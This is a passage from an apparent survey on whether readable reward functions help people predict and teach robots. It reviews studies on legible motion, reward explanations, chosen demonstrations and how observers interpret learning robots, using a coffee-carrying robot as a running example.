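The table assumes that training finds the best policy, but training often doesn't. In the HIL-SERL experiments, robots trained on the same reward for inserting a memory card ranged from complete failure to complete success, depending on how much human help they had. Someone who read only the reward would have predicted the same result for all of them. Even potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, can affect the policy a robot has if training stops early.

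A policy can also learn a behavior that only coincided with high reward during training. Suppose the laptop was at the left end of the table on every practice run. "Keep away from the laptop" and "keep to the right" would earn the same points, and the policy network may learn either rule. If someone moves the laptop to the right end, a robot that learned to keep to the right will carry coffee over it and lose 6 points on every trip.

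This resembles causal confusion in a reward model, but the remedy is different. Here the reward still gives the right score, so more practice with the laptop in other places should correct the policy. When the reward itself is confused, more practice makes the robot better at the wrong thing. Reading a correct reward can't reveal a confused policy, so the obvious test is to move the laptop and see what the robot does.

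Another option is to read the policy. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a policy in an understandable form, such as rules, a decision tree or an equation, and 34 that fit an understandable imitation to an opaque policy. A readable policy is a more direct way to predict behaviour than a readable reward. But an imitation may differ from the original in situations where nobody compared them.

### Expected movements and revealing movements

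*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways a robot's movement can be easy to understand. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, and the robot is going to take the right-hand one. Most people would expect the hand to move in a straight line. But the straight lines to the two cups start close together, so someone who doesn't know which cup the robot will take has to wait to find out. If the hand swings out to the right first, its goal is clear sooner.

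Dragan and colleagues model observers as expecting the robot to keep its costs low. In a simplified version for this example, the cost is distance, and the observer's probability that the robot wants the right-hand cup is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/10))

where d is how many centimetres further the hand is from the left-hand cup than from the right-hand one. The table compares the two movements when the hand has covered half the forward distance:

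| Movement | Total length | Distance to right cup | Distance to left cup | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41.2 cm | 20.6 cm | 25.0 cm | 61% |
| Swings 10 cm further out | 45.6 cm | 20.6 cm | 32.0 cm | 76% |

The second movement is more legible, but it is 4.4 cm longer and less like what people expect.

A readable reward doesn't guarantee that people can infer the robot's goal from its movement or predict its movement from the goal. If the reward penalizes distance, the best policy moves the hand in a straight line, and an observer who knows the reward still can't tell halfway through which cup the robot is reaching for. To make the hand swing outward and show its goal earlier, a designer would have to add a term for how soon an observer can identify the goal. If the reward penalizes time instead, the fastest movement for an arm with seven joints may be a curve that nobody expects.

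Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how surprising the movement may become. In its studies with novices, legibility increased significantly within the limit. Beyond it, people found the movement confusing and became significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

### Explaining the reward in full or in summary

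In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) compared how well a broad range of explanations helped people understand rewards with different numbers of features. With more features, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but giving people all or nearly all of it increased their workload.

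The next best approach was abstraction, which groups related features. For the coffee robot, it might replace separate distances to a laptop, a phone and a tablet with "distance to electronics". In complex settings, abstraction was associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

These results support readable rewards as long as they are short. They also suggest that adding terms to fix faults only works up to a point, since each new term makes the whole reward harder to understand.

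Knowing a robot's reward also appears to be distinct from knowing how it will behave. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed four measures of how closely a person's reward matches a robot's, and tested them in an experiment. A statistical analysis found two underlying components. One was agreement about features and weights, and the other was agreement about the policies that follow from them.

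### Knowing what matters and choosing a path

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used one measure of each kind. For the first, participants ranked features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise orderings that the participant's ranking shares with the correct one, divided by the number of distinct orderings that appear in either. Suppose the correct ranking is laptop, person, tilt, and a participant answers person, laptop, tilt. The participant correctly ranks both distances above tilt but reverses laptop and person. The two rankings share two of four distinct orderings, so the score is 0.5.

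For the second measure, participants drew the path they thought would earn the most:

score = 1 − (best return − person's return) / (best return − worst return)

If the best path earns −14, the worst earns −24 and the person draws one that earns −16, the score is 0.8.

The explanations were heat maps that divided a grid of 25 squares, or a chart of colours, into one to eight regions. The researchers varied how well the regions matched the reward. They measured the mismatch, called distortion, as the average squared error when someone predicts each reward from its region. Two equally simple maps, with the same number of regions, can differ greatly in distortion. If four squares are worth 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1, grouping the two good squares and the two bad ones gives predictions of 0.9 and −0.9 and an error of 0.01. Pairing 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8 gives an error of 0.82, because the prediction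 is 0 everywhere and doesn't separate good squares from bad.

After exclusions, 45 people completed the grid study and 45 the colour study. Each person saw two rewards, one that changed gradually and one that did not. The table shows correlations, where −1 would mean that scores always fell as distortion rose:

| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and chosen path | Complexity and workload |
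|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, gradual | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, gradual | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined the two rewards in each study, complexity was significantly linked to workload in both studies. In the colour study, the link between distortion and the chosen path was still not significant (p = 0.12).

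People who saw better colour maps therefore had a better idea of what was valuable, but they did not choose significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some participants found the best path by luck, even with a useless map. The colour map was also separate from the grid where people drew their paths, so they had to translate one into the other. In the first study, the map lay on the grid.

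People must translate a readable reward to the robot's surroundings, which is a serious difficulty. The people in this study only had to relate a colour chart to a small grid, and relating a formula to a kitchen would be harder. One practical response is to draw the reward where the robot works, for example by shading the part of the table where the laptop penalty applies. The person would still have to work out the robot's path.

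### Learning the reward from chosen examples

People can also learn a robot's reward by watching what it does. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) argue that people need a feel for a robot's trade-offs to anticipate its behaviour, but don't need to be able to write down the reward formula. Their system chooses the situations in which the robot demonstrates its behaviour so that people learn those trade-offs quickly.

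Good examples lie close to the point where the robot's choice changes. If the coffee robot takes a 5-second detour around the laptop but not a 7-second one, an observer can infer that the laptop penalty is between 5 and 7. The observer would learn nothing about the penalty from a hundred trips across a table with no laptop on it.

Huang and colleagues used a simulated self-driving car whose reward was a weighted sum of five features. The weight on closeness to another car was −64, while the other four were between −0.1 and −1. They describe this reward as "not overly cautious" about other cars, although the weights might suggest an extremely cautious driver. The weight on closeness can't be compared directly with the rest because they scaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but did not scale closeness in the same way. In this case, a few well-chosen videos might give a more accurate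 impression than the formula.

To choose the videos, the system simulates an observer who starts with many possible sets of weights and rules some out after each example. If the observer reasons perfectly, one example is enough, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different trajectory. Real people can't see such small differences, so the researchers tried several models of imperfect observers, including one who rules out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different trajectory.

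The researchers tested the examples on 191 online participants, of whom 161 passed an attention check. In each of six new traffic situations, people saw four trajectories and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and this rating became their score, positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong. Examples chosen for the observer who notices only visible differences led to significantly better scores than the single example chosen for a perfect observer (p = 0.025), but not significantly better scores than eight examples from random situations, shown to another 33 people (p = 0.23).

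People's scores depended on whether they had seen both sides of a choice, while the number of examples made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.03). With the same reward, the car sometimes sped up to merge in front of another car and sometimes slowed down to merge behind it. People who had seen only one of these maneuvers tended to assume that the car always did it, and they scored worse on the other than people who had seen neither.

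The researchers then added examples so that people saw every type of behaviour, and recruited 63 more participants. Well-chosen examples with full coverage beat the random examples (p = 0.049), though this result is borderline and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Random examples with full coverage did not significantly beat the ordinary random ones.

Users who see the coffee robot avoid the laptop in three demonstrations may conclude that it always will, so they also need to see it go past a laptop, even though that demonstration makes the robot look worse. The method is limited by its assumptions that the robot follows its reward perfectly and that the observer already knows which features matter.

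### What people infer while a robot is learning

People who give feedback during training face a harder problem, because the robot's behaviour keeps changing. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how observers understand a learning robot. They began with nine interviews in which people watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice, and said what they thought was happening.

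The researchers found four main themes in the 264 statements from the interviews: the learner's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. One inference was that the character wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward had no term for safety. This mistake is easy to make because a fall ends the attempt, so a trained character avoids the holes. But someone who believes the character has a safety goal might expect it to keep well away from holes even when walking beside them doesn't reduce its reward.

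In a larger study, 34 participants watched a cleaning robot learn to cross a room without breaking vases, and a robot arm learn to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. They saw three videos of each task, from early, middle and late in training. After each video, they estimated how much the robot had learned and answered an open question about each of the four themes, giving 816 open answers in all.

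Participants judged the robots' progress well. They thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the arm later, and the robots' actual scores followed the same pattern.

Participants' accounts of what the robots had learned were less reliable. The researchers had described each robot's objectives and rewards before the videos, but people still added goals that a human helper would have. The arm's reward depended on how far the box was from its target, with 1,000 points for delivery, yet one participant thought the arm was trying to "safely place it across the table for the patient". Another thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants, when its algorithm only kept a table of estimated values for each position and action.

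Comments that the robots lacked knowledge almost disappeared by the last videos. That is reasonable if the robots have learned their tasks, but a robot with a hidden fault, like Kalra and Brown's CartPole agent, can look just as competent. Participants did not have to predict what the robots would do in a new room, so the study can't show how much their mistaken ideas would have mattered.

### Teaching with the robot's mistakes

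School pupils sometimes learn more from correcting a wrong answer than from solving a problem themselves. Narayan (2025) applied this idea to teaching people about robots in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis that appeared online in August 2026. Participants learned about two simulated robots, a taxi that delivers packages on a small grid and a robot that can ride a skateboard to save energy. Plain shapes represented features such as mud and recharge stations, so participants had to infer the reward value of each from demonstrations.

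Between demonstrations, participants took tests in one of three formats:

| Test format | People in first session | People who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the robot's path | 14 | 12 |
| Predict the path and explain why | 13 | 8 |
| Explain what is wrong with a given path, then correct it and explain why | 12 | 10 |

The wrong paths reflected common mistakes from an earlier study. One path took the taxi through mud. People who make this mistake believe that the penalty for crossing the mud is smaller than the penalty for the two extra steps to go round it, when it is larger.

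Everyone who answered wrongly saw the correct path. All participants then predicted the robots' paths in new layouts, immediately and again 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted the correct predictions and measured how many fewer points each predicted path earned than the best path.

None of the thesis's six hypotheses was supported. The test format had no significant effect on the number of correct paths, either immediately (p = 0.53) or a day later (p = 0.87), or on the points lost (p = 0.70 and 0.93). The robot being predicted mattered much more. People lost significantly more points with the skateboard robot, whose penalties and rewards were more finely balanced.

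Narayan nevertheless concludes that explaining and correcting improved people's memory of the policy. This may be true, but the study doesn't show it. Both groups that wrote explanations got more paths right on the second day than on the first, while the other group got fewer, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.59 for correct paths and 0.23 for points lost). Only eight to twelve people per group returned, and Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 per group.

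The written explanations are more informative about rewards. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mainly weighed benefits against drawbacks, for example deciding that a recharge station was too far away to be worth a visit. These 15 generally predicted the robots' behaviour better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. This fits the idea that people who think in terms of the reward can anticipate behaviour. However, the other groups had only one to four members each, and people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to think this way.

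### Feeling informed

An explanation can make people feel that they understand a robot without helping them predict what it will do. In pilot studies, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A person with a wrong idea about mud could therefore give the highest ratings to tests that didn't correct it. In the main study, the group that corrected wrong paths did not report a significantly greater improvement in understanding. Narayan suggests that the wrong paths often contradicted people's beliefs, which people may have experienced as confusion.

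Huang and colleagues' confidence score combines certainty and accuracy in a single number. Suppose two people each get three of the six test situations right. One reports a confidence of 7 when right and 2 when wrong, and averages +2.5. The other reports 2 when right and 7 when wrong, and averages −2.5. They predicted equally well, but only the first knew when to trust their own judgement. The low scores after one-sided examples could therefore mean that people were wrong more often or that they were more confident when they were wrong, and either would be a problem for someone deciding whether to stand near the car.

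People do not reliably prefer the explanation that helps them. In Merker and colleagues' study, several participants preferred watching the robot's path to hearing an explanation, although watching did not improve their demonstrations. Researchers evaluating a readable reward should therefore ask people to predict the robot's behaviour in new situations, and should measure their confidence separately.

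### Does better understanding lead to better feedback?

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) plausibly argues that people who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding of their goals will teach it more efficiently. For example, if the coffee robot's reward has a laptop penalty of 2, a user who reads this can focus on the laptop instead of demonstrating the whole task again.

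In most experiments on understanding, participants did not go on to teach a robot. Sanneman and colleagues had participants rank features and draw paths, and Huang and colleagues had them pick trajectories, but neither group used the answers to train a robot. Hilpert and colleagues asked people how they would teach the robots they were watching, but gave them no way to do it. Merker and colleagues did connect an explanation to the feedback that followed, but their participants learned only which feature was in doubt, not the whole reward.

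A direct test would measure both prediction and teaching in the same people. Half the users could read the coffee robot's reward while the other half watched it work for the same length of time. Everyone would then predict its path in several unfamiliar kitchens, correct the robot, and let it train on their corrections. If the readers predicted better and their robots also improved more, that would be good evidence for the whole argument. If only their predictions were better, the readable reward would still be useful to people working near the robot, but there would be less reason to expect it to help them teach.
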